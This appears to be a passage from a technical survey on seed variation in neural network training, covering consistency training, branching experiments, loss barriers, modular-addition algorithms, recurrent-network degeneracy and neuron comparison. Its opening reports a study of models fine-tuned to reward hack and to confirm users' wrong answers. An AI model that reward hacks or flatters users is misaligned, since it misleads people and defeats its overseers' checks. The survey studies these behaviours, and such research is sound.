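In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned models to misbehave, then tested whether consistency training made their behaviour better or worse. In consistency training, a model learns to give similar outputs across related inputs or repeated samples, mostly without human labels. One such method lowered the rate of reward hacking by an average of 27.7 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 28.6, but reward hacking increased in about 20% of the runs.

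The standard deviation measures how much individual runs differ, and the uncertainty of the average is smaller. If the roughly 25 runs were independent, the standard error would be 28.6/√25 ≈ 5.7 points, and a 95% interval for the average reduction would run from about 16 to 40 points. The method would clearly have a real effect on average, but a developer who applied it once could still get a worse model.

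But the 25 runs came from five base models with five seeds each, rather than from one recipe. The average reduction was 61.3 points for one base model, 44.7 for another and 36.7 for a third. For the overall average to be 27.7, the other two must have had almost no reduction between them. Differences between base models then account for at least roughly four-fifths of the variance, and seeds for the rest. Treating each base model as one observation gives a 95% interval that runs at least from an increase of about 8 points to a reduction of about 63. Five base models are too few to establish that the method would help on another.

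Africa and Mani mainly report how many runs moved in each direction, which is less sensitive to extreme values. Across seven methods, sycophancy, here the tendency to confirm a user's wrong answer, fell in only 43 of 174 runs. These counts combine runs with different base models, methods and seeds.

Their results apply only to models that had learned to misbehave, because they excluded runs in which the initial fine-tuning failed to produce the bad behaviour. They had also planned to study subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a preference from data that seems unrelated to it. They dropped it because the model acquired a measurable preference in fewer than 20% of 25 runs.

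## Branching experiments: when in training the outcome is settled

Training from many seeds only shows how often each outcome appears. To find out when in a run the outcome is settled, an experimenter saves a checkpoint partway through, makes several copies of it, and finishes training each copy with different randomness. If the copies end up alike, the outcome was settled by the checkpoint, and if they differ, it still depended on chance. Blount used the same logic when he revived frozen *E. coli* from different generations to see which could evolve citrate use.

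### Straight lines between trained networks

The experimenter also needs a way to decide whether two finished copies are alike. Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019), in *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, trained pairs of copies of image classifiers with different data orders and augmentation. They then mixed the finished weights of each pair in 30 different proportions and measured the error of every mixture. If W₁ and W₂ are the two sets of weights and E is the error, the barrier between them is

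max E(αW₁ + (1 − α)W₂) − ½[E(W₁) + E(W₂)]

where the maximum is over all α between 0 and 1. The same formula works with loss in place of error. In the earlier one-weight example, with loss (w² − 1)²/4, the solutions 1 and −1 both have zero loss. The loss at their midpoint is 0.25, so the barrier is 0.25.

Frankle and colleagues called a checkpoint stable if the barrier between its copies was below 2%. Two networks without a barrier are linearly mode connected, and researchers usually say they lie in the same basin. *Model Merging* (2026) explains that developers can merge such networks by averaging their weights without raising the loss.

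For all but the smallest network, copies made at the very start of training ended in different basins, and some mixtures of their weights did no better than random guessing. Copies made a little later ended in the same basin:

| Network | Training images | Share of training before copies became stable |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | Handwritten digits | 0% |
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 1.5% |
| ResNet-20 | CIFAR-10 | 3% |
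| Inception-v3 | ImageNet | 16% |
| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 20% |

These figures use test error. On training error, ResNet-50 became stable later, and Inception-v3 did not become stable at any checkpoint they tried.

Copies made later also have less training left in which to drift apart, which alone could have produced this pattern. To check, Frankle and colleagues gave copies of the two CIFAR-10 networks a full-length training run regardless of when they branched, and the results were the same.

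Copies of ResNet-20 made at step 0 had identical starting weights but reached different basins. The data order and augmentation in roughly the first 2,000 of its 63,000 steps, rather than the starting weights, determined which basin it reached. This is path dependence in Desjardins's sense, which ordinary seed experiments cannot show.

### What a barrier does and does not show

Two networks can compute the same function even when a barrier separates them. Take the model f(x) = w₂w₁x with the weights (2, 0.5) in one run and (0.5, 2) in another. Both compute f(x) = x, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), computes 1.5625x. The straight line between them crosses a barrier, while the curve w₁w₂ = 1 joins them without any error. Based on earlier work, Frankle and colleagues expected curved paths of this kind to connect all the networks they examined.

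Two networks can compute different functions even when no barrier separates them. In the earlier model with two weights and one constraint, one run ended at (0.7, 0.3) and another at (0.25, 0.75). Every mixture of these weights also sums to 1, so the loss is zero along the whole line between them. Yet the runs predict 0.4 and −0.5 on the unfamiliar input (1, −1). A network may therefore settle into a basin early in training while its behaviour on unfamiliar data is still undetermined.

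Permutation symmetry also creates barriers, since two networks may have the same neurons in different orders. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that if a network is wide enough, reordering the neurons removes the barriers between most solutions that training finds. If they are right, different seeds mostly lead to the same basin, except for the order of the neurons.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) tested this on independently trained networks by searching for the order of the second network's neurons that best matched the first. It compared either the neurons' weights or their responses to the same images. Reordering the neurons removed the barrier for handwritten digits and for very wide ResNets on CIFAR-10, and lowered it by 67% on ImageNet. Networks of ordinary width on CIFAR-10 still had barriers, but a failed search is weak evidence against the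 conjecture, because even a network with three hidden layers of 512 neurons has about 10³⁴⁹⁸ possible orders, too many to check them all.

Averaging can also damage a network, which may account for part of a measured barrier. *REPAIR* (2022) reports that neurons deep in an averaged network hardly respond to changes in the input. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes weaker and stronger versions of the conjecture. In one strong version, a single reordering of each network has to work for all pairs at once.

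### Basins and strategies in BERT

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, asked whether models in different basins behave differently. They used the 100 BERT models that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned, whose accuracy varied widely on sentence pairs where judging by word overlap gives the wrong answer. The models all started from the same pretrained weights, so they amount to a branching experiment that branches at the end of pretraining.

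Juneja and colleagues compared the five best models on those pairs with the five worst, measuring loss on ordinary MNLI data. The best models connected well to one another, and so did the worst, but loss barriers tended to separate the two groups. Pretraining therefore had not determined which basin a model would reach. Earlier work on images, by contrast, had found that fine-tuning runs from one pretrained model end in the same basin.

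They then sorted the models into two clusters by the largest barrier on any part of the line between each pair. Models in the larger cluster tended to use shortcuts that depend on sentence structure, while those in the smaller cluster treated a sentence more like an unordered bag of words. Cluster membership also predicted behaviour in a second task, judging whether two questions mean the same thing, when models were tested on questions with rearranged words.

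On the question task, they also followed the models through fine-tuning. Some of the poorly generalizing models near the boundary between clusters moved towards the cluster that generalized better. Those near the centre of their own cluster moved closer to it as training continued, so more training would probably not have changed their strategy.

The models don't divide quite cleanly into two basins with two strategies. Those near the boundary behaved in intermediate ways, and the clusters also differed in accuracy on ordinary data. But differences in neuron order probably don't explain the barriers. When Juneja and colleagues applied the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues to BERT's attention heads, the best match left every neuron in its original position.

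Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, looked for the layers in which the two kinds of model differ. They took the ten best and ten worst of the same 100 models and stitched pairs together, feeding the output of one model's early layers directly into the other's later layers. If the two models represent sentences the same way where they are joined, the combined model should still work.

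Joining models at an early layer barely reduced accuracy on ordinary MNLI data, whichever groups they came from. When the first model supplied more than three-quarters of the layers, pairs from the same group still worked, but mixed pairs lost significant accuracy. The models therefore seem to share most of their processing and to differ mainly in the last few layers. Because Brown and colleagues chose models from the extremes, their result is weaker evidence about the 80 models in between.

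### A single changed weight

Frankle and colleagues gave the two copies different randomness for the rest of training. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) instead changed one copy slightly at a chosen moment and then trained both with identical randomness, so any later difference must come from that change.

Kwok and colleagues found that changing a single weight of a ResNet-20 at the start of training reliably produced a barrier by the end. The same changes had much less effect when made 0.5% of the way through. After the halfway point, only changes about a tenth the size of the starting weights produced a barrier.

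The one-weight model shows how a run can become harder to divert. At w = 0.01, a nudge of −0.02 sends the run to −1 instead of 1. Once the weight reaches 0.5, only a nudge below −0.5 has the same effect.

Kwok and colleagues did not find exponential growth in either the barriers or the distance between the copies' weights, although the term "butterfly effect" comes from chaos theory, where small differences grow exponentially. Summers and Dinneen had also found that the sensitivity needs at least one hidden layer. In a linear classifier, changing a weight by one bit did not alter any test predictions.

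Reordering neurons did not lower the barriers between Kwok and colleagues' copies at all. They take this as a sign that the copies compute different functions, since reordering usually lowers barriers somewhat even between independently trained networks. This is suggestive, but Ainsworth and colleagues could not find a reordering that removed the barrier between ResNet-20s of ordinary width either.

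The training recipe affects how fragile a run is. Raising the step size more slowly at the start, using larger batches, and using a wider, shallower network each made ResNets more stable, while weight decay and the Adam optimizer made them less stable. Combining the wider network with the slower rise helped further but did not eliminate the barriers caused by changes at the start of training.

Pretrained networks were usually far more stable than newly initialized ones, but longer pretraining did not always help. Kwok and colleagues fine-tuned MultiBERTs checkpoints from 20,000, 200,000 and 2 million steps of pretraining. The last checkpoint gave the largest barriers on two of five language tasks. They found a similar effect when they fine-tuned OLMo, a more recent language model, on mathematics problems.

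A result from Summers and Dinneen seems to conflict with the idea that training settles early. They trained copies of a classifier identically for a number of epochs, then introduced randomness. When they waited 50 of the 500 epochs, the final accuracies varied nearly as much as when randomness was present from the start, and the variation shrank only gradually with longer delays.

The likely explanation is that they measured test accuracy, while Frankle and colleagues measured barriers. Two networks in one basin can still disagree about individual images, and Jordan's analysis implies that such disagreements produce most of the variation in test accuracy. So the basin could be settled after 3% of training, while the answers to borderline images might not be settled until much later. But the two experiments used different networks and schedules, and nobody appears to have measured both test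 accuracy and barriers on the same copies.

### How long training remembers its starting point

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (*Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, 2026) studied a related question, whether the overall size of the random starting weights still matters at the end of training. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 with starting weights of 25 different sizes, using ten seeds for each size, and compared average test accuracy.

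With plain gradient descent and a small step size, average test accuracy fell from 85.0% for the smallest starting weights to 58.6% for the largest, although all the networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training images. Training for 5,000 epochs instead of 300 hardly changed these results. With the optimizers Adam, AdamW and Muon, the gap was only 4.0 to 4.7 points. Under a standard, well-tuned recipe with larger steps, momentum, weight decay and data augmentation, the gap was 0.0 points and accuracy rose to 94.2%.

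Forgetting depends on the step size and the strength of weight decay as well as the number of epochs. After K steps with step size η and decay strength λ, weight decay alone shrinks each weight to roughly e^(−ηλK) of its original value. Ignoring the gradual fall in step size, Das and colleagues estimate ηλK at 0.94 in one setting, which leaves about 39% of the original weight, and at 4.7 in another with stronger decay, which leaves about 1%. The measured gaps in accuracy were 17.4 points in the first setting and less than 1 point in the second.

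Das and colleagues averaged over seeds before comparing, so runs with different seeds could still end up different even where the gap is zero. The size of the starting weights can stop mattering during training while their exact values still affect the outcome. Weight decay seems to have opposite effects on these two influences, since it erased the influence of size here but made the ResNets of Kwok and colleagues more sensitive to changes in their weights.

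### How much is settled at a checkpoint

Barriers show roughly when a run's basin becomes fixed. For a specific behaviour, an experimenter can calculate how much of the outcome is already settled at a given checkpoint.

Suppose that runs end with either strategy A or strategy B. The experimenter saves a checkpoint from each of many runs at the same step and trains several continuations from each. Half the checkpoints lead to A in 90% of continuations, and the other half lead to A in 10%. If p is a checkpoint's probability of leading to A, the total variance of the outcome, counting A as 1 and B as 0, splits into two parts:

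total variance = Var(p) + E[p(1 − p)]

Half of all continuations end with A, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each checkpoint's p is 0.4 away from the average of 0.5, so the variance between checkpoints is 0.4² = 0.16. The variance within a checkpoint is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. Training before the branching point therefore accounts for 0.16/0.25 = 64% of the variance in the outcome, and later randomness accounts for the remaining 36%.

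With many checkpoints, two continuations of each are enough to estimate this share. Two continuations of one checkpoint agree with probability 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, while continuations from unrelated runs agree half the time. Cohen's κ is then (0.82 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.64, which matches the earlier answer.

Training from independent seeds would show only that half the runs end with A. The result would be the same whether the starting weights or the last few batches decided everything. Branching at several steps separates these cases. If copies made at step 0 give a share of 10%, the starting weights account for that much, and the other 54 points are path dependence, the effect of what happened between step 0 and the later checkpoint.

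Branching also simplifies the earlier test of whether the outcome depends causally on a single batch, because all the continuations, with and without that batch, can start from the checkpoint just before it.

The calculation needs checkpoints from several independent runs. Suppose a developer has only one run, and 90% of the continuations from its checkpoint end with A. Chance events earlier in that run may have made A likely, in which case another run could have come to favor B. Or the recipe may lead to A 90% of the time from any checkpoint, in which case the run's earlier training did not change the odds. The developer cannot distinguish these cases by running more continuations from the same checkpoint.

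## Small networks taken apart: whether runs learn the same algorithm

When a network is very small and its task is simple, researchers can sometimes use its weights and activity to work out how it computes its answers, which test scores and loss barriers do not show. They can then check whether training with another seed produces the same method.

### Clock arithmetic

The best-studied task is modular addition, in which sums wrap around. On a 12-hour clock, a three-hour meeting that starts at 10 ends at 1, because 10 + 3 − 12 = 1. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on the same kind of addition with 59 in place of 12, so that 40 + 30 gives 11. The network receives each number as an arbitrary symbol and must learn from examples how the symbols relate. There are only 59² = 3,481 possible pairs of numbers, so a researcher can test every one.

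Nanda and colleagues (2023) found that a small transformer solved this task with what researchers now call the clock algorithm. It places each number a on a circle, at the angle wa. Here w = 2πk/p, p is the number at which sums wrap around, and k is a whole number called the frequency. The network stores the coordinates of each point, cos(wa) and sin(wa), and combines those of the two inputs:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

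sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The result is the point at the sum of the two angles. The network then gives each candidate answer c the score cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. On the 12-hour clock with k = 1, the angles for 10 and 3 are 300° and 90°. They add up to 390°, which is the same direction as 30°, the angle for 1.

With one circle and p = 59, the correct answer scores 1 and the best wrong answer scores cos(2π/59) ≈ 0.994, which leaves little margin for error. Different frequencies give high scores to different wrong answers, so networks use several circles and add the scores. With frequencies 3, 17 and 44, the correct answer scores 3 and the best wrong answer scores only about 1.94.

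No frequency suits the task better than another. Multiplying every number by 5 turns each correct sum modulo 59 into another correct sum, and turns a circle of one frequency into a circle of another. If the starting weights and training examples are chosen without favoring any number, every frequency must be equally likely across seeds. There are 29 distinct frequencies and 3,654 ways to choose three of them, so two runs will rarely use the same set.

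### The pizza algorithm

The clock algorithm has to multiply the two inputs together, which a transformer can do with its attention. Zhong and colleagues trained a transformer whose attention was fixed to weight both inputs equally, and it reached perfect accuracy by another method.

The pizza algorithm uses the same kind of circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoints of 10 and 3, 5 and 8, and every other pair that adds up to 1 lie on the line through the centre at 15° and 195°. Pairs with a different sum lie on a different line, and the lines cut the circle into slices like a pizza. The network in effect doubles the midpoint's angle, since 15° and 195° both double to 30°, the position of 1. It can do this with absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, and two simple neurons are enough to compute an absolute value.

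The score for candidate c is now

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The new factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. It is zero for numbers on opposite sides of the circle, such as 9 and 3 or 10 and 4. These pairs all have their midpoint at the centre, so the midpoint doesn't distinguish their sums. No two numbers are exactly opposite when p = 59, but some come close. Different circles have different opposite pairs, so several circles together can distinguish sums that one circle can't. Zhong and colleagues found that a pizza network's accuracy was 100% with six circles and fell to 32.8% when they left it only one.

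The score formulas give a way to tell the algorithms apart. In a pizza network, the score of the correct answer depends on the distance between the inputs, while in an ideal clock network it does not. Zhong and colleagues measured this on a scale from 0, where the distance fully determines the score, to 1, where it has no influence. The result was 0.17 for their example pizza network and 0.85 for their example clock network. They also compared the effects of small changes to each input. The effects are the same if the network begins by averaging the inputs, but generally differ if it multiplies them. Their similarity was 99% in the pizza network and 33% in the clock network.

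### Architecture or seed?

To find out what leads to each algorithm, Zhong and colleagues trained many networks with attention ranging from fixed and equal to fully learned. Among networks with clean circles, those with weak attention mostly used the pizza algorithm and those with strong attention mostly used the clock, with a fairly sharp boundary between them. In wider networks, the boundary lay at stronger attention, which they suggest is because widening a network adds more to its ordinary layers than to its attention.

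These experiments show that the settings strongly affect which algorithm a network learns, but they provide little evidence about the effect of the seed. Each run had its own attention strength, and in some experiments its own width, so a difference between two runs could come from the settings or the seed. A better test would fix the settings near the boundary between algorithms and train many networks that differ only in seed.

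The two algorithms also describe only some of the networks. Of the one-layer transformers, 34% arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6% to 12% of networks with two to four layers. Others arranged them along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues did not analyse in detail. Zhong and colleagues also suggest that one network may use the clock algorithm on some circles and the pizza algorithm on others.

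### Combining shuffles

Modular addition is a group operation, and so is doing one rearrangement of five objects after another. There are 120 such rearrangements, and combining any two gives one of the same 120. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained small networks to predict the result of combining two rearrangements.

They proposed an algorithm that works for any group and includes the clock as a special case. It uses a representation, which assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined element. The network looks up ρ(a) and ρ(b), multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(a)ρ(b)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. If c is correct, the product is the identity matrix, which has the largest possible trace. For modular addition, the matrices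 are rotations. A rotation by angle θ has trace 2cos θ, so the score is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the clock's.

A group has several basic representations, just as modular addition has several frequencies. The main network that Chughtai and colleagues examined used two of the six non-trivial representations of the group of shuffles of five objects. It learned the "sign" representation around epoch 250 and the "standard" one around epoch 50,000. The sign representation records whether a shuffle takes an even or odd number of swaps, and the standard one uses 4 × 4 matrices. Networks consistently used this kind of method across seeds and settings, but they varied in how many representations they learned, which ones, and in what order. Chughtai and colleagues took this as evidence for weak universality, in which networks share general principles, and against strong universality, in which they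 share the same circuits.

### Two explanations of the same networks

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) repeated this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and concluded instead that neurons detect simple facts about the combined shuffle, such as whether it moves object 1 to position 5. The shuffles that share such a fact form a coset.

One pair of neurons can make this check. Suppose the first shuffle contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on which position it moves object 1 to. The second shuffle contributes −4, −2, 0, 2 or 4, depending on which position's object it moves to position 5. If the two positions match, the contributions cancel and object 1 ends up in position 5. Otherwise the sum is positive or negative. One neuron responds to positive sums and the other, with the signs reversed, to negative ones, so one of them is active whenever object 1 ends up somewhere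 else. Checking all 25 combinations of object and position identifies any of the 120 shuffles.

Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that the two teams had each described part of the same structure. The matrices of a representation can move a small set of arrows among themselves, as turning a tetrahedron exchanges its corners. In the standard representation for five objects, they move five evenly spaced arrows in four dimensions. Each neuron's response depends on where one of these arrows goes. The shuffles that send that arrow to the same place form a coset, and they all produce the same response. The neuron therefore uses a single representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had found, and responds equally to all members of a coset, as Stander and colleagues had found.

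This also explains why networks learn the standard representation much more often than a close relative, though both use 4 × 4 matrices. A complete circuit needs a neuron for every pair of arrows in the representation's smallest set. The standard representation needs five arrows and therefore 25 neurons, while the relative needs ten arrows and 100 neurons. The recipe therefore makes some representations more likely than others, and the seed affects which ones a run acquires.

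To test their explanation, Wu and colleagues trained 100 networks on five objects from random starting weights, and all had perfect accuracy. For each network, a program used the explanation to try to prove a minimum accuracy without testing every input. The program proved at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks and gave no useful guarantee for roughly half. When it used the coset explanation alone, it gave no useful guarantee for any network.

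A proof can fail because the program was too cautious, even if the network uses the same algorithm. But when Wu and colleagues inspected the networks, 45 of them departed from the explanation in specific ways. Some lacked neurons for certain pairs of arrows. Others combined the arrows inconsistently and had higher loss and larger weights, which suggests that training had settled on a worse solution. This is better evidence of variation between seeds than the clock and pizza experiments, because here attention and width did not vary along with the seed.

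The dispute also showed that a common kind of test can seem to support an account of a network even when the account is wrong. Stander and colleagues had altered parts of their networks and checked that the effects fitted the coset account. Wu and colleagues got similar effects when they made the same alterations to a network that the coset account could not describe.

### One algorithm after all?

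*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clock and pizza networks carry out the same abstract algorithm, based on the Chinese remainder theorem. By this theorem, the remainders after division by 3 and by 4 determine any number from 0 to 11. To add 10 and 3 on a 12-hour clock, one can therefore add their remainders separately. Dividing by 3 leaves remainders of 1 and 0, which add to 1. Dividing by 4 leaves 2 and 3, which add to 5, and 5 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The only number from 0 to 11 with both remainders equal to 1 is 1, so the answer is 1.

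This can't work exactly for 59, which is prime. McCracken and colleagues propose that networks use an approximate version. Each neuron responds when the answer lies within a certain arc on a circle of a given frequency. Many answers fall within that arc, but arcs on circles of other frequencies contain different sets of answers, and only the correct answer lies in all of them.

A few random frequencies are provably enough, and the number needed grows only with the logarithm of p. For p = 59, the formula from the proof implies that five random frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.5 with at least 90% probability. In experiments, the number of frequencies grew at about this rate in clock networks, pizza networks and networks without attention. First-layer neurons in all three closely followed simple sine waves, and in many networks, replacing neurons with fitted waves left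 accuracy at 100%. Later layers in deeper transformers needed a more complicated formula.

The abstract algorithm could have failed to describe these networks. For example, a network that had memorised all 3,481 answers as a table would not fit it. But networks that fit the description can still differ in which frequencies they use, because the algorithm's first step is to take random frequencies.

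| Level of description | Do accurate networks agree? | What differences depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | Yes, on every input | No differences |
| Abstract remainder algorithm | Yes, according to McCracken and colleagues | No differences found |
| Clock or pizza | No | Mainly attention and width |
| Frequencies | Usually not | The seed, if the network uses only some of them |

The finer levels matter to anyone who wants to change a network. Removing the circle with frequency 17 would damage a run that relies on it but not one that uses other frequencies. The difference between clock and pizza also matters. When Zhong and colleagues left each network with only one circle, the pizza network failed on pairs of inputs certain distances apart, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on distance.

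Changing the architecture can remove the choice of frequencies. McCracken and colleagues found that networks with one hidden layer and a fixed input code for each number learned all of the roughly p/2 frequencies, as earlier work had reported. Networks with another layer, or with learned input codes, learned only a handful, and the researchers do not know why. For p = 66, which is not prime, networks favoured frequencies that share a factor with 66. This is consistent with the earlier symmetry argument, because multiplying by 2 or 3 is not reversible modulo 66, so the frequencies are not all interchangeable.

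### Thousands of recurrent networks

Neuroscientists often model the brain by training recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time and carry an internal state from each step to the next. *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* (2021) found that networks with identical hyperparameters reached qualitatively different solutions, which fell into a few types.

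In *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024) studied such differences in 3,400 networks, 50 per condition. The four tasks were remembering the latest signal on several channels, comparing two pulses separated by a delay, generating waves of a requested frequency, and tracking a position from speed and direction. All networks on a given task were trained to a similar low loss.

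Huang and colleagues use the term solution degeneracy for the variation among networks that perform equally well, and measure it in three ways. To compare behaviour, they test the networks on longer sequences or delays than those in training and take the standard deviation of their errors. To compare dynamics, they fit a linear rule to how each network's internal state changes over time, then measure the distance between each pair of rules after the rotation or reflection that best aligns them. To compare weights, they measure the distance between two networks' weights after reordering the neurons to match as closely as possible.

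| Change | Variation in dynamics | Variation in weights | Variation in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder task | Falls | Rises | Falls |
| Stronger feature learning | Falls | Rises | Rises |
| Larger network | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Penalty favouring sparse or simpler weights | Falls | Falls | Falls |

With stronger feature learning, the reshaping of hidden layers described earlier under the rich scaling, networks had more similar dynamics on familiar sequences but behaved more differently on longer ones. This is the most important result for anyone who hopes to predict a network's behaviour from its internals. Huang and colleagues suspect overfitting, because average errors on the longer sequences also rose. Larger errors tend to have a larger standard deviation, so part of the increased difference between networks may reflect worse performance rather than a greater variety of strategies.

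The weight results are similarly complicated, because harder tasks move the weights further from their starting values, which can increase the distance between two networks even if their methods are no more different. The benefit of size also depends on holding the strength of feature learning constant. Huang and colleagues warn that simply widening an ordinary recurrent network can weaken feature learning and make the dynamics more varied.

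In a Kempner Institute article on the study, Huang and Rajan (2026) recommend larger networks, harder tasks or weight penalties to researchers looking for mechanisms that runs share. Noise may also help. *A theory of noisy linear recurrent neural network learning dynamics* (Vastola and Rajan, 2026) shows in a simplified model that noise inside a network can make some otherwise equivalent solutions better than others.

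An average distance does not show whether networks fall into two types or vary continuously, and Huang and colleagues leave tasks with several distinct solutions to future work. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) adds that all three measures describe a population and are undefined for a single network. A developer with one trained model therefore cannot calculate them.

Different training runs can share parts of a mechanism without sharing all of it. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) trained networks to produce brain-like rhythms and found several internal structures for the same task. In most runs, though, the group of neurons behind the slow theta rhythm stayed relatively independent of the others. Identifying the stable parts of the mechanism required repeated training.

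### From toy tasks to large models

These experiments show that perfect accuracy on every possible input does not determine which method a network has learned. They also show that the method is hard to identify. Two teams gave conflicting explanations of the same kind of one-layer network, even though mathematicians completely understand the task it was trained on.

Studies of small networks cannot show how often large models trained from different seeds would learn different methods. Modular addition may exaggerate the variation between seeds, because its symmetry makes many frequencies exactly interchangeable. Few language skills have such a symmetry, so a training recipe may favour one solution more strongly for them. The trend towards agreement between runs in larger recurrent networks also suggests this, but the widest of those networks had only 512 neurons.

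In another respect, the toy tasks are too easy, because every accurate network gives the right answer to every possible sum. A difference in method therefore never changes the behaviour of an intact network. In a language model, such a difference can change behaviour, as it did for the BERT models on unfamiliar sentence pairs.

Chughtai and colleagues chose such small networks because whether runs learn the same circuits affects how researchers should study large ones. If they do, findings from small models should carry over to the models people use. If runs share only general principles, researchers should put more effort into automated methods that can examine the model of interest directly.

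## Comparing neurons, features and representations across runs

Nobody can yet read the whole algorithm of a large model from its weights, so researchers test whether two runs work alike inside by comparing parts of them, such as single neurons, attention heads or the activity of a whole layer. Each comparison needs a rule for what counts as a match, and that rule can make two models look more or less alike than they are.

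### Matching neurons by correlation

The order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, so neuron 17 in one run need not correspond to neuron 17 in another. To find matches, researchers show both networks the same inputs, record how strongly each neuron responds, and correlate every neuron in the first network with every neuron in the second. They then match each neuron in the first network to the neuron in the second with the highest correlation. A stricter version allows each neuron to be matched only once.

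*Convergent Learning* (Li, Yosinski and colleagues, 2015) compared neurons across four copies of an image classifier trained from different starting weights. Only some neurons had close counterparts in the other networks. Small groups of neurons could carry the same information as a group in another network even when their individual neurons did not match.

In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024), Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues compared how neurons from five training runs of GPT-2 responded to 100 million tokens of text. Only 1% to 5% of neurons, depending on the model, responded consistently to the same inputs across runs.

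The other 95% or more may still encode the same information. Suppose one network has two neurons that encode independent quantities u and v, while another has neurons that encode u + v and u − v. Both networks hold the same information, but no neuron in one correlates with a neuron in the other at more than 0.71. If each quantity were spread evenly over 100 neurons, the correlations would be 0.1.

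Correlations can also exaggerate similarity, because the best match among many candidates will look good by chance. The smallest GPT-2 has 36,864 neurons of this kind. Even if none were related to a given neuron, the best match on 100 random inputs would typically have a correlation of about 0.4. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this by using a very large sample and subtracting the correlation that remained after they randomly mixed the other model's neurons.

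Even a perfect correlation shows only that two neurons respond to the same thing. For example, both could respond to full stops while one makes a new line more likely and the other makes a capital letter more likely.

### Matching attention heads by their job

Attention heads are easier to match when researchers know what they do. Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025), in *Embryology of a Language Model*, studied four runs of a small language model with 3 million weights and two layers of eight heads. The runs had different starting weights and data orders. Earlier work had already identified the induction heads, which continue repeated sequences, and the previous-token heads that supply them with information:

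| Seed | Previous-token heads (first layer) | Induction heads (second layer) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 and 4 | 6 and 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 4 | 0 and 3 | 1 and 3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that which head does which job is contingent. Much of the difference between runs is only in how the heads are numbered, because swapping two heads in the same layer, along with all their weights, leaves the model's output unchanged. The number of heads doing each job is a more meaningful difference. Two runs have two heads for each job and the other two have one, although these counts depend on the cutoff for calling a head an induction head.

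Layers cannot be swapped in this way, so a head's layer is a real property of the run. In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) tested how nine seeds of the smallest PolyPythias model (14 million weights) handle ambiguous words. For example, "lamb" means meat in "marinated lamb" and an animal in "friendly lamb". In each run, they looked for the head that attended most from the ambiguous word to the word that settled its meaning.

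The timing was similar in all nine runs, with the largest changes in attention between steps 1,000 and 2,000, but the head was in layer 3 in about half the runs and in layer 4 in the rest. A researcher who had studied one run and then looked in the same layer of another would often have missed the head.

It is less clear whether these heads all perform the same function. In the test sentences, the word that settles the meaning comes directly before the ambiguous one. When Rivière and Trott inserted a phrase such as "sort of" between them in the standard Pythia run, one of its two leading heads attended to the inserted phrase instead. Some of the matched heads may therefore attend to the previous word, whatever it is. Disabling the leading heads made the standard run worse at telling meanings apart, but the comparison across seeds measured only attention.

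Rivière and Trott also describe the runs as differing only in their starting weights. But the PolyPythias seeds change the data order too, so either the starting weights or the data order could have determined the layer.

### Centred kernel alignment

Researchers can compare whole layers without matching individual neurons or features. The most common measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA), compares the pattern of similarities among a set of inputs in one layer with the pattern among the same inputs in another. If one layer represents a cat and a dog as similar and a car as different, CKA measures how closely the other layer matches that pattern.

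Let X be a table of the first layer's activity, with a row for each input and a column for each neuron, and let Y be the same for the second layer. After subtracting each column's average, linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The top of the fraction equals a sum over all pairs of inputs, in which each term multiplies the pair's similarity in one layer by its similarity in the other. The bottom scales the result to lie between 0 and 1.

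CKA ignores rotations and uniform changes of scale, so it gives a score of exactly 1 when comparing a network whose neurons compute u and v with one whose neurons compute u + v and u − v, even though the individual neurons do not match well.

Centered kernel alignment (CKA) gives the most weight to the features that vary most. Suppose two layers share one feature, and each has ten others unrelated to anything in the other layer. If the shared feature has ten times the standard deviation of each of the others, CKA is 10,000/10,010, or about 0.999, even though the layers share only one of their 11 features.

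Too few inputs can also inflate the score. Two layers of 1,000 neurons with unrelated random activity have a CKA of about 0.5 on 1,000 inputs and about 0.01 on 100,000.

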